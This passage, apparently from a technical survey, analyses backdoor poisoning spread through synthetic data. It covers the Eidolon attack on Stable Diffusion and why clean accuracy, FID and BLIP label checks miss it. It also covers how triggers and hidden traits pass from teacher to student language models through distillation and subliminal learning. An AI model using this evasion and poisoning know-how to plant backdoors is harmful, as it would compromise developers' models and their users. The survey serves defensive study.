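All six scores are higher than the clean generator's, although Lu and colleagues describe them as stable. For each trigger, the score is higher when the whole class is marked. An increase from 10.03 to 16.01 is large for this measure. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) reports scores between 9.7 and 11.2, depending on the version of the network, for the 50,000 real training photographs in CIFAR-10. By this measure, the generator with SIG's stripes produced better images than the real photographs.

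Generated images can score higher than real photographs because the Inception Score never compares the two. Barratt and Sharma give an example with two overlapping classes of numbers, where a generator gets the best possible score by producing only extreme values, far outside the real data. A high score may mean only that the images are unusually easy for the network to sort into separate categories.

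It is still hard to see how the stripes could have had so large an effect. The score is defined as

Inception Score = exp(average of KL(p(y|x) || p(y)))

Here p(y|x) is the network's prediction for one image, p(y) is its average prediction over the whole set, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A rise from 10.03 to 16.01 means the average KL rose by 0.47, from 2.31 to 2.77. If the stripes affected only the target class, which is a tenth of the images, the KL for those images would have to rise by about 4.7, to roughly 7. The network would then have to assign each striped aeroplane to a single category with almost complete certainty, and spread the aeroplanes over more than a hundred categories.

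That seems very unlikely, so either the poison also changed the other nine classes or Lu and colleagues computed the clean and poisoned scores differently. But a general change in the pictures should also have raised FID by more than 0.44, because FID uses features from the same network, and a difference in computation would not explain why the score rises with the amount of poison. The published figures are not enough to identify the cause.

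Few developers would have taken the Inception Score of 16.01 as a warning, whatever its cause. A higher score normally counts as better, so 16.01 looks like an improvement to anyone who does not know the score of real CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Searching the trained classifier

A developer can also examine the finished classifier for a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then briefly retrains the network on them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) searches, for each class, for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to that class. It flags a possible backdoor if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

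Both defences worked on early backdoors. Removing inactive neurons cut the ASR of one face-recognition backdoor from 99% to 0%, even without the retraining. In a sample run of Neural Cleanse on a backdoored classifier for German traffic signs, the pattern for one class had a size of 16, while the median over all classes was 64.

SIG's stripes are harder to remove, even when the classifier learned them directly from photographs. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compares several defences on CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the trigger moves each class to a different one:

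| Defence | Accuracy, SIG | ASR, SIG | ASR, small patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 84.34% | 94.41% |
| Fine-Pruning | 88.99% | 69.52% | 66.13% |
| Neural Cleanse | 94.66% | 84.34% | 94.41% |
| Fine-tuning | 87.98% | 2.83% | 3.68% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 93.60% | 0.87% | 0.69% |

Fine-Pruning lowered accuracy by almost six points and left most of the backdoor in place. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) also found that a SIG backdoor resisted it, in a test where the attacker had carefully selected which pictures to mark. Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor uses neurons that clean images leave inactive. Liu and colleagues themselves built an attack that breaks this assumption by making clean and triggered images activate the same neurons. A clean-label backdoor may do the same without being designed to, because the classifier learns the trigger from genuine pictures of the target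 class.

Neural Cleanse had no effect on either SIG's stripes or the small patch. It relies on the trigger being small, and the stripes cover the whole picture, but that doesn't explain why it failed on the patch. Wang and colleagues also assume that most classes are unaffected, whereas every class was a target in these classifiers, so none would stand out. Lu and colleagues' attack has only one target class, which should suit Neural Cleanse better, but the size of the stripes would remain a problem.

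The last two rows of the table show that these backdoors could be removed. Adversarial neuron pruning, which removes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in their weights, almost eliminated the SIG backdoor and lowered accuracy by about one point. A developer with some clean photographs from a trusted source could apply it to any classifier trained on downloaded images, even without knowing the trigger.

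## Eidolon: one image generator and twelve classifiers

Lu and colleagues kept every label correct, so checking the labels would not have exposed their poison. Dirty-label poison usually needs fewer images, but a developer can search for it by having a second model check whether each picture matches its label. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026) presented Eidolon, a dirty-label attack that passes this check, in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*. They altered Stable Diffusion once, and classifiers of twelve different designs acquired a backdoor from its pictures.

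A word in the prompt triggers Eidolon. The word is either a common misspelling of the target class's name or one found mainly in descriptions of that class. When a request for a cat contains the word, the generator draws something else, such as a dog, with a visual pattern on it, and the developer labels the picture "cat". Prompts without the word produce ordinary pictures.

The attacker therefore needs no access to the developer's noise or prompts, as long as the developer happens to use the trigger word. How likely that is depends on how the developer writes prompts. Al Nahian and colleagues cite evidence that people make about 2.5 to 3 spelling mistakes per 100 words, so someone who typed thousands of prompts by hand would sometimes misspell "cat". But most developers would type "cat" once and have a program insert it into a fixed sentence, so the misspelling would appear in every cat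 prompt or in none. A word typical of the class is a more realistic trigger, at least when the prompts are varied captions. In the experiments, the researchers put the trigger words into the prompts at regular intervals, so the results don't show how often real users would type them.

### Four tests for the attacker

Al Nahian and colleagues propose four tests that an attack on a generator must pass to spread a backdoor to many classifiers. The table lists each test, as summarized on the website Paper Notes, next to the closest check a developer could make.

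| Test | What the attack must achieve | Closest check by a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data quality | Prompts without the trigger word give good training images | Looking at samples, computing FID, comparing classifier accuracy |
| Trigger consistency | Prompts with the word give a consistent visual pattern on an object from another class | None without knowing the word |
| Label correctness | An automatic check accepts the marked images as the target class | Having another model check the labels |
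| Passive infection | A classifier trained in the normal way acquires the backdoor | Measuring ASR, which requires the visual pattern |

"Label correctness" is a misleading name, because the labels on the marked images are wrong. It tests whether a model that checks those labels accepts them.

Five earlier attacks on text-to-image models failed the passive infection test. According to the Paper Notes summary, ResNet-20 classifiers trained on those generators' images of the CIFAR-10 classes had attack success rates (ASRs) between 0% and 12.89%, compared with 99.66% for Eidolon. The earlier attacks' designers wanted to change the generator's images and were not targeting downstream classifiers. Classifier accuracy did not distinguish Eidolon from the earlier attacks, since it was 82.85% with Eidolon and ranged from 81.51% to 83.46% with the others. The two least accurate classifiers both had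 an ASR of zero.

### Accuracy gains and attack success

The experiments imitate a developer with few labelled photographs. Al Nahian and colleagues kept 8% of the photographs in each of three collections and added pictures from the altered generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Dataset | Classes | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
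| TinyImageNet | 200 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on the two CIFAR datasets and five others on TinyImageNet, including two vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks used in most of the earlier experiments. Each dataset had one target class and nine victim classes. The generator draws the visual pattern slightly differently each time, so the researchers tested ten versions of the pattern in each setting and reported the median attack success rate (ASR).

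The Paper Notes summary reproduces some of the main results:

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, photographs alone | Accuracy with generated images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-44 | 80.47% | 83.39% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-44 | 40.18% | 51.27% | 98.22% |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 34.73% | 46.47% | 98.67% |
| TinyImageNet | ViT-B (transformer) | 13.24% | 23.67% | 90.67% |

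The attack success rate averaged 99.52% on CIFAR-10, 96.09% on CIFAR-100 and 94.36% on TinyImageNet. If the TinyImageNet average covers all five classifiers, the attack must have succeeded about 88% of the time on Swin-T, the other transformer, which would make the transformers somewhat less susceptible than the rest.

A developer would see only the accuracy columns, which make the generated images look like a clear success. As in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy gain over training on photographs alone may hide a loss caused by the poison. The gains are largest on the two harder datasets, where the developer has the most reason to use a generator. But some of these classifiers are too inaccurate to deploy. ViT-B misclassified three quarters of the TinyImageNet photographs even after the improvement.

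On CIFAR-100, Al Nahian and colleagues also varied the number of generated images. Increasing it from 5,000 to 20,000 raised a ResNet-20's accuracy from 46.52% to 49.23% and its ASR from 88.67% to 94.67%. A developer who generated more images to improve accuracy would also have strengthened the backdoor.

The backdoor also affected classes that the attack had not used. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-44's attack success rate was 98.22% for the nine victim classes and 91.23% over all classes. The corresponding rates for VGG-16 were 94.67% and 69.85%. These classifiers had evidently learned to respond to the pattern whatever object it appeared on, some much more consistently than others.

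Changing the target class or the type of trigger made little difference to ASR on CIFAR-10. ASR stayed between 97.91% and 99.87% across all ten target classes. When the trigger was a word typical of the class rather than a misspelling, ASR averaged 98.51% over the seven classifiers.

The attack had more visible flaws on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a newer architecture. In a first attempt, the visual pattern also appeared in pictures from ordinary prompts, where a developer could have noticed it. A revised version reached an ASR of 91.30% in a narrower test with birds as the only victim class, but some pictures were grainy or had unnaturally sharp edges.

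### A stronger backdoor at the same accuracy

In the most informative experiment, Al Nahian and colleagues changed only how often the trigger word appeared in the prompts. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs and 10,000 generated images each time:

| Probability of the trigger word | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 83.06% | 50.26% |
| 1% | 83.25% | 83.53% |
| 2% | 83.00% | 94.21% |
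| 5% | 82.85% | 99.66% |

ASR nearly doubled, while accuracy varied by at most 0.40 percentage points, or 40 of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. A single score of about 83% on a test of this size has a standard error of about 38 photographs, so the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. A higher ASR also did not always come with lower accuracy, since the classifier with an ASR of 83.53% was more accurate than the one with 50.26%.

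The researchers say this test used 4% of the photographs, but that is probably a slip, because the figures in the last row exactly match the main result for ResNet-20, which used 8%.

It is less clear how many marked images the probabilities represent. If they apply to all 10,000 prompts, the number rises from 50 to 500. At the highest rate, half of the 1,000 cat pictures in the set would then show something else, and anyone who opened the folder would notice. If the probabilities apply only to the cat prompts, the number rises from 5 to 50. Someone who looked at 50 random cat pictures would then have a 92% chance of finding at least one marked picture at the highest rate, but only 22% at the lowest. Even at the lowest rate, the backdoor worked on half of the triggered photographs.

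On either reading, looking at pictures from the affected class is more informative than measuring accuracy. The marked pictures still look like the victim class, and the pattern covers roughly 6% or 11% of the picture in the standard versions, so a person should be able to see that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog with an odd patch on it.

### FID between the original and the altered generator

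Al Nahian and colleagues report FIDs of 16.81 for CIFAR-10, 13.82 for CIFAR-100 and 8.31 for TinyImageNet. They call these scores low and conclude that the attack preserved image quality. But the scores compare the altered generator's images with those from the original Stable Diffusion, not with real photographs. The scores therefore measure how much the attack changed the images, which could have become better or worse.

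Interpreting them requires a reference value, the FID between two sets of pictures from the same unaltered generator. This value is above zero because each set is a finite sample. The covariance matrix of 2,048 features contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers, which a developer with 10,000 pictures can estimate only roughly. The estimates from the two sets therefore differ slightly, which raises the FID. The effect shrinks as the sets grow.

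Al Nahian and colleagues call their FID scores low, but they don't report the FID between two sets of images from the original generator, so the claim has little support. If that baseline were 15, a score of 16.81 would mean the attack had changed very little, but if it were 3, the change would be considerable.

If the researchers computed the scores on the same sets of generated images they used for training, CIFAR-10's smaller set would explain part of its higher score. But the sets for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were equal in size, so set size would not explain why their scores differ by more than five points.

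Another comparison in the study does include the missing reference. The researchers generated pictures from 100 dog prompts with each generator and used CLIP to measure how alike the pictures were:

| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Original with original | 0.6904 |
| Altered with altered | 0.6927 |
| Original with altered | 0.6889 |

Pictures from different generators were almost as alike as pictures from the same one. They also matched their prompts about equally well, scoring 0.3129 for the original generator and 0.3079 for the altered one. These results are better evidence than the FIDs that Eidolon doesn't affect ordinary output. But they cover only one class, dogs, and the marked pictures appear when the user asks for cats.

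Stable Diffusion is public, so a developer who suspected that a copy had been modified could use the original to repeat either comparison and recalculate the reference value. A large difference wouldn't prove that the copy had a backdoor, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes a generator's output.

### A label check that stops only the crude versions

For the label check, Al Nahian and colleagues used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. They asked it whether marked pictures contained the object named by the label, as a careful developer might do before training. They tested Eidolon and two cruder versions of the attack, then removed the pictures that BLIP rejected and trained a ResNet-20 on the rest:

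| Version of the attack | Marked pictures that passed BLIP | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crudest version | 0.50% | 83.11% | 3.36% |
| Intermediate version | 0.60% | 83.55% | 3.50% |
| Eidolon | 97.22% | 83.26% | 99.76% |

The check was very effective against the cruder versions. An ASR of about 3% is close to what a classifier without a backdoor would score here. The triggered test pictures came from the nine classes other than the target, and a classifier that is wrong 17% of the time would label about 2% of them "cat" if its errors were spread evenly.

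Against Eidolon, the automatic label check using BLIP accepted 175 of 180 marked pictures, and the classifier trained on the remaining data had a nearly perfect backdoor. BLIP matched the pictures to the label "cat" when they still looked like dogs to a person. Passing such a check therefore shows only that one model's output matches the labels.

This experiment also comes close to a comparison with a clean generator, because BLIP removed nearly all the poison from the two cruder versions. The classifier with a working backdoor scored 83.26%, between the 83.11% and 83.55% scored by the two without one. At this level of poisoning, accuracy on clean photographs did not reveal the backdoor.

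### Purifying the input

A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know the trigger can try to destroy it in every picture before classification. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP) does this with a diffusion model that partly redraws each picture. Al Nahian and colleagues applied it, with its default settings, to a WideResNet-28-2 trained on CIFAR-10:

| | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Without purification | 85.56% | 99.80% |
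| With purification | 52.62% | 18.68% |

Purification removed most of the backdoor's effect but more than tripled errors on clean photographs. Some of the backdoor probably remained. A classifier that is wrong 47% of the time would label about 5% of the other classes' pictures "cat" if its errors were spread evenly, well below the observed 18.68%.

In this case, the developer would do better to discard the generated images. The same type of classifier scored 82.87% when trained on the 4,000 photographs alone. Discarding the generated images lowers accuracy by less than three points, compared with 33 for purification, and avoids the generator's backdoor entirely.

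Al Nahian and colleagues suspect that classifiers trained on few photographs and many generated images are especially sensitive to distortions from purification. They could test this by purifying the inputs of a classifier trained on the full set of photographs. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, so even light redrawing may erase much of the object.

Other researchers have found similar weaknesses. *BadToken* (2025) tested ZIP on a backdoored model that describes pictures in words. The purified pictures looked good, but enough of the trigger survived to activate the backdoor, particularly when the trigger was a patch. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) says that existing purification methods often degrade image quality, and proposes one that uses a description of the picture's content to help restore it. It reports that this method reliably removes backdoors from classifiers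 and other models while keeping the picture's content intact. If that holds for classifiers trained mostly on generated images, it would remove the main objection to purification, though every picture would still need processing for as long as the classifier was in use.

### Repairing the classifier

For these reasons, Al Nahian and colleagues consider it more practical to repair the classifier itself after training. Such methods are called white-box defences because they assume access to a model's parameters or training data (*BDFirewall*, 2025). Here, the developer has both, having trained the classifier. The repair also happens only once, so it adds no work for each new picture.

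*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a method whose final step prunes the parts of the network most closely associated with the backdoor's class. The paper tests the method on convolutional networks and vision transformers, against nine traditional backdoor attacks and three that depend on later compression of the network. For the traditional attacks, the method greatly reduced the attack success rate and kept accuracy the same or slightly improved it.

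Once in the classifier, Eidolon's backdoor should resemble traditional ones, because the classifier learned it from a local pattern on wrongly labelled pictures, much as the network in *BadNets* learned the yellow square. Adversarial neuron pruning, which almost eliminated a small-patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, might therefore work too. Both methods act on the classifier, so the poison's origin in a generator should not affect them.

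Defences that examine the generator are less promising. Methods such as ELIJAH search for a trigger in the starting noise, but Eidolon starts from ordinary noise and has its trigger in the prompt. According to the Paper Notes summary, developers often don't apply backdoor defences to classifiers they trained themselves, because they trust them. Eidolon depends on that trust, since the attack assumes that nobody tries to repair the classifier.

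## Synthetic text: poison that often fails to pass on

Eidolon works only if the developer happens to type the trigger word, and experiments with language models suggest this may be rare. Developers often use one language model to write training text for another, much as they use generated images to train classifiers. In most of the experiments, ordinary backdoors in the first model did not reach the second.

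### Few prompts contain the trigger

*Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) considers two developers. The first trains a language model on partly poisoned data. The second collects prompts from public datasets, real users or paid writers, has the first model answer them, and trains a new model on the answers. The attacker controls part of the first developer's data but none of the second developer's prompts.

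The researchers fine-tuned Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. They tested five published backdoors, each with three goals. They gave the poisoned models ordinary prompts and counted how many answers contained the attacker's content. The ranges in the table cover all five backdoors.

| Effect of the trigger | ASR, poisoned model | Poisoned share of generated text | Poisoned share, modified attacks |
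|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies with harmful requests | 85–90% | 0.00–0.12% | 22–67% |
| Model answers negatively | 25–100% | 0.00–0.45% | 53–71% |
| Model refuses to answer | 54–100% | 0.00–0.40% | 26–79% |

One of the five was a text version of the attack from *BadNets*. It made the model refuse every triggered request, but only 0.02% of the generated text was poisoned. The published shares fit a sample of 4,000 answers, so 0.02% was probably a single answer. The highest share for an ordinary backdoor, 0.45%, would be only 18 answers.

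Liang and colleagues explain this by the prompts. They searched more than 4.3 million prompts in public collections for the poisoned topics, and the share of relevant prompts ranged from 0.00% to 0.24%. If a share s of the prompts activates the poison, and the model then gives the poisoned answer with probability r, the poisoned share of the text is

s · r

This cannot exceed s. An attacker can raise r by putting more poison into the first model's training data, but s depends on the second developer. Liang and colleagues therefore expect that an ordinary backdoor would not spread even at a poisoning rate of 40%.

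The formula's assumption that unrelated prompts never bring out the poison is not quite true. The researchers also planted opinions and false facts that needed no trigger, such as the claim that the mathematical constant e is 3.14. In one test, this claim appeared in 1.10% of the generated text. That is more than the share of relevant prompts in any collection, so the model probably sometimes produced it for unrelated prompts. This result and several of those for backdoors are above 0.1%, although Liang and colleagues write that the poisoned share stayed below that level.

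They then modified the attacks so that the poison also appeared in answers to clean prompts, which raised its share to between 22% and 79% for the backdoors. One version lowered the first model's attack success rate, in one case from 100% to 18.5%. Another kept it at 69.5% or higher.

The evidence on the second model is more limited. Liang and colleagues report that the modified attacks achieved an attack success rate (ASR) on it comparable to the first model's, but they show downstream ASR only in a graph. The graph covers five generations of models, each trained on text from the one before. ASR fell sharply after the first generation with ordinary poisoning but stayed high with the modified attack.

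### What the second model learns

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained Qwen and Gemma models to refuse any request that contained a trigger, then used them as teachers for other models, the students. Each student learned from 3,000 texts, either answers to ordinary questions or sequences of numbers. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered requests. The students refused 1.72% on average, slightly less than the 2.19% they refused before this training.

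When Mansurov and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's probabilities as well as its words, the average refusal rate rose to 20.47%, and the highest was 85.5%. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before choosing one, and these probabilities contain information about the backdoor that the finished text mostly leaves out. An image classifier trained on a generator's pictures is like the students that saw only finished text.

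*Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of putting the trigger in the training prompts. The teachers refused requests that contained a rare two-letter string. When none of the 3,000 training prompts contained the string, the students responded to it no differently from other two-letter strings. When 150 of the prompts ended with it, students in all three model families refused at least 95% of requests that ended with it. When the string appeared at random places in those 150 prompts instead, the refusal rates for the three families were 16%, 47% and 79%.

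Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor even without the teacher, when Sumit and colleagues replaced its answers with human ones and added the refusal to the 150 triggered prompts. Keeping the trigger out of the data would have prevented this, but checking the teacher would not have. The Qwen student did need the teacher, and it learned the backdoor from 150 triggered prompts but not from 60.

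Some backdoors can spread even when the full trigger hardly ever appears. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) confirms that existing backdoors do not reliably pass from teacher to student, but describes an attack whose trigger combines common words. The individual words appear often enough for the student to learn the backdoor from the teacher's probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues used this kind of trigger in the test that reached 85.5%. The trigger was no more successful than the others when the student learned from finished text alone.

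### Quality checks for text

For text, benchmark scores take the place of clean accuracy. Sumit and colleagues used 798 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their Gemma students scored the same with and without poison. All the students scored well below their teachers, which the researchers attribute to the students' smaller size. As with image classifiers, a test of ordinary questions does not activate the backdoor.

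Perplexity, a common automatic measure of text quality, is lower when a language model finds the text easier to predict. For a text of n tokens w_1 to w_n,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_(i−1)))

Here p is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Unlike FID, perplexity can be calculated for a single text or a few words within it, so it can flag a suspicious passage.

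Liang and colleagues reported only one quality measure, a check for sudden rises in perplexity within a text. They applied it to the examples that poisoned the first model, not to the text that model generated. The check caught 87.2% of poisoned examples when the poison was inserted at random places, but only 29.2% when it was better hidden. It also flagged 13.6% of clean examples.

Liang and colleagues tested equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which makes the check look more useful than it would be in practice. In a training set of 5,000 examples with 2% poison, it would flag about 666 clean examples along with 87 of the 100 crudely poisoned ones. If the poison were better hidden, it would flag only 29 of the 100, and someone would have to read about 700 flagged texts to find them.

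People or other language models can also rate the text or look for signs of poisoning, but their success depends on how visible the poison is. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), filters based on word counts and on a model's judgement caught every poisoned example in a standard dataset with a trigger word, but at most about 6% of a subtler poison that also passed between different model families. Such filters flagged roughly the same share of clean text.

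Testers can also mismeasure ASR even when they know the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues first counted only answers containing the exact refusal sentence they had taught the teacher. Because the students refused in their own words, every student had an ASR of 0% by this measure, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered requests.

### Subliminal learning

All of these filters rest on the assumption that harmful training data look unusual in some way. A 2025 study by Cloud and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*, challenged that assumption. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned a student model, a copy of the original without the owl instruction, on the remaining numbers. As Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, the student named the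 owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

The effect was strong when teacher and student had the same base model (the same trained weights to start from) and largely disappeared when their base models differed. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps explain why. If the student starts from the teacher's base model, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher wrote moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

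A simplified version of the argument uses squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by a small change Δ. On any input, its output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step of size η changes the student's weights by about

η · JᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ is η||JΔ||², which is never negative, so the student does not move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from other weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's and the argument no longer applies.

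Later work has weakened the condition somewhat. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer between small models that shared neither their initial random weights nor the order of their training data. In 19% of these runs, the student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than in any control run, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points. When teacher and student were the same model, the figures were 97% and 35.3 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model told to love cats. A student based on the same Qwen model then named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

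The effect can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, and usually weakened or disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights, though in a much smaller model.

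When the effect does occur, reading the data may not reveal it. Gisler and colleagues had a model that favored dolphins paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, then removed paraphrases that changed the meaning or contained words associated with dolphins. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the original sentences criticized dolphins, the difference was still 18.1 points. For owls, the difference was only 3.6 points and could have been due to chance.

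Unlike a fondness for dolphins, a backdoor depends on a trigger, so the student must also learn when to misbehave. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trigger and its response can also pass through unrelated data. The teacher model answered in French 95.5% of the time when a prompt contained a female name. Students with the same base model, trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences, did so 23.5% of the time, and never answered in French when the prompt contained a male name or no name.

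With finished text alone, the rate peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. This took 4.5 million sequences, 1,500 times as many as each of Mansurov and colleagues' students was trained on. Having less data may be why those students learned almost nothing, but the different triggers may also have contributed.

Egan and colleagues propose examining the student's weights instead of the data. They train copies of the base model on several datasets from the same teacher and look for a weight change that is nearly the same in every copy. Exaggerating that change makes the trait obvious in the model's answers, so the defender does not have to know in advance what to look for. They demonstrated the method on animal preferences. A backdoor would be harder to recognise this way if its effect appeared only with the trigger even after the change was exaggerated.

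### Why images give the trigger more opportunities

Likewise, a backdoor in an image generator will normally reach a classifier only if ordinary sampling produces pictures containing the trigger. Generators whose backdoors need marked noise therefore produce clean training pictures, whereas TEMPO-Diffusion puts the trigger in some pictures during ordinary sampling.

Image datasets also make the attacker's task easier. Prompts for a language model cover many subjects, and at most 0.24% of those Liang and colleagues examined concerned a poisoned topic. But someone building a traffic-sign classifier has to request images of stop signs, probably thousands of times. If a dataset has ten equally common classes, a trigger tied to one class name can appear in response to a tenth of requests, as in Lu and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10.

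Even a trigger that appears often may not be enough to backdoor a classifier, as Pan and colleagues found with several of theirs. Hidden signals like those in subliminal learning seem a smaller concern for images. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits, but the teacher and student models started from the same weights. An image classifier rarely shares its starting weights with the generator.

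## Why accuracy on clean images does not reveal a backdoor

In most of the image experiments, a working backdoor lowered the classifier's accuracy by a few points at most, and often by less than one. With Eidolon, the attack success rate (ASR) nearly doubled while accuracy hardly changed. The score on a test set depends on how well the classifier handles ordinary pictures, how many test pictures contain the trigger, and which labels those pictures have.

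### A trigger missing from the test set

Let q be the share of test images that contain the trigger, A_clean the accuracy on the other images, and A_trig the accuracy on the triggered ones. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) · A_clean + q · A_trig

The attack success rate (ASR) affects only A_trig, the accuracy on images that contain the trigger. If the test set has no such images, their share q is zero and A_trig doesn't count toward overall accuracy. A classifier with an ASR of 100% then gets the same score as one with no backdoor, provided that both are equally accurate on clean images.

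Suppose a traffic-sign classifier is 97.5% accurate on clean images, and its developer tests it on 8,000 photographs, as many as in the CALISA test set. One sign in a thousand happens to have a yellow square on it, and the square always makes the classifier give the wrong answer. The eight such signs in the test set lower measured accuracy to 0.999 × 97.5%, or 97.4%. The standard error of the score is about 0.17 points, or 14 photographs, so the developer could not distinguish this loss of about 0.1 points from chance.

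Most triggers would be rarer than that. If the square appeared on one sign in 100,000, a test set of 8,000 would have an 8% chance of including at least one such sign. The expected loss in accuracy would be about 0.001 percentage points, and the developer would need roughly a billion photographs for that loss to exceed two standard errors.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan classifier. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on held-out customers, but random checks miss errors on applications that real customers rarely submit. A dishonest contractor could then sell applicants advice on which digits of the requested amount to change to get any loan approved.

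### Test images from the poisoned generator

A synthetic test set may well contain the trigger, but its labels, like the training labels, come from the developer's requests. If a request for a cat produces a dog with a patch on it, the image is labeled "cat", and a backdoored classifier that predicts "cat" is scored as correct. On these images, A_trig rises with ASR instead of falling.

For example, suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and 20% of the "cat" pictures are marked dogs, so that q is 2%. Two classifiers each get 90% of the unmarked pictures right. The one with the backdoor calls every marked dog a cat, so it scores 0.98 × 90% + 2%, or 90.2%. The other ignores the patch and recognises the dogs, but these answers count as errors because the pictures are labelled "cat", so it scores 88.2%. A developer choosing between them would pick the one with the backdoor. The same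 could happen if the developer saves several versions of one classifier during training and keeps the one that does best on generated images, much as Adamkiewicz and colleagues did. The two classifiers would be equally accurate on photographs without the patch.

With clean-label poison, the marked picture does show a cat, and both classifiers can label it correctly. The backdoored one may recognise a few marked cats it would otherwise have missed, which in this example could add at most 0.2 points to its accuracy.

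The argument requires that the classifier has learned the backdoor and that the trigger always appears with the same label. In preliminary tests by Aiken and colleagues, some generators of German traffic signs put the mark in pictures of two requested classes. Similar marked signs would have appeared under both labels, and no classifier could have classified them all correctly. Aiken and colleagues removed this overlap before training any classifiers.

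Accuracy on synthetic images falls when the generator draws wrong or unrecognisable objects and gives the classifier no other clue to the label. If a tenth of the images were like this, a classifier that got 90% of the others right would score about 81%. TEMPO-Diffusion's poisoned CIFAR-10 generators probably had general damage of this kind under DDIM. A low score is therefore worth investigating, but a backdoor can still work when the score is high.

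### Room for a second rule

The formula does not explain why clean accuracy stays high in a classifier that has also learned the attacker's rule. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied dirty-label backdoors in two-class classifiers. They attribute the high clean accuracy to many classifiers having room for a second rule that never affects ordinary inputs.

Imagine pictures with only three pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, in which the third pixel is always black. A picture belongs to class A if the first pixel is brighter than the second. A linear classifier could compute the score

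x_1 − x_2 + 10 · x_3

and choose class A whenever the score is positive. On ordinary pictures x_3 is zero, so the classifier makes no mistakes. If an attacker sets the third pixel to 1, the score is at least 9 and the classifier always chooses class A. No test on ordinary pictures could distinguish this classifier from one that ignores the third pixel.

Manoj and Blum define a classifier's memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which it could give any labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. If pictures have d pixel values but vary in only s independent directions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s. When d is large enough compared with s, even a random pattern will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker does not need to see the data.

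It has been proved that a backdoor is possible if the capacity for triggered inputs is at least one, and impossible, under the proof's definition of a successful attack, if it is zero. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once, a result that *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) also presents. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs does not grow with the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny.

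In one of the paper's examples, a linear classifier has zero capacity for exceptions because its boundary must pass through the origin and ordinary inputs fill a solid region around that point. Any change to the boundary then misclassifies some ordinary inputs and lowers accuracy. A more flexible classifier can be vulnerable even when ordinary inputs fill the space. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the correct class switches once in that range, and the classifier can switch up to 101 times. It then has room for at least 50 exceptions, each so narrow that a random test number has zero probability of landing on it.

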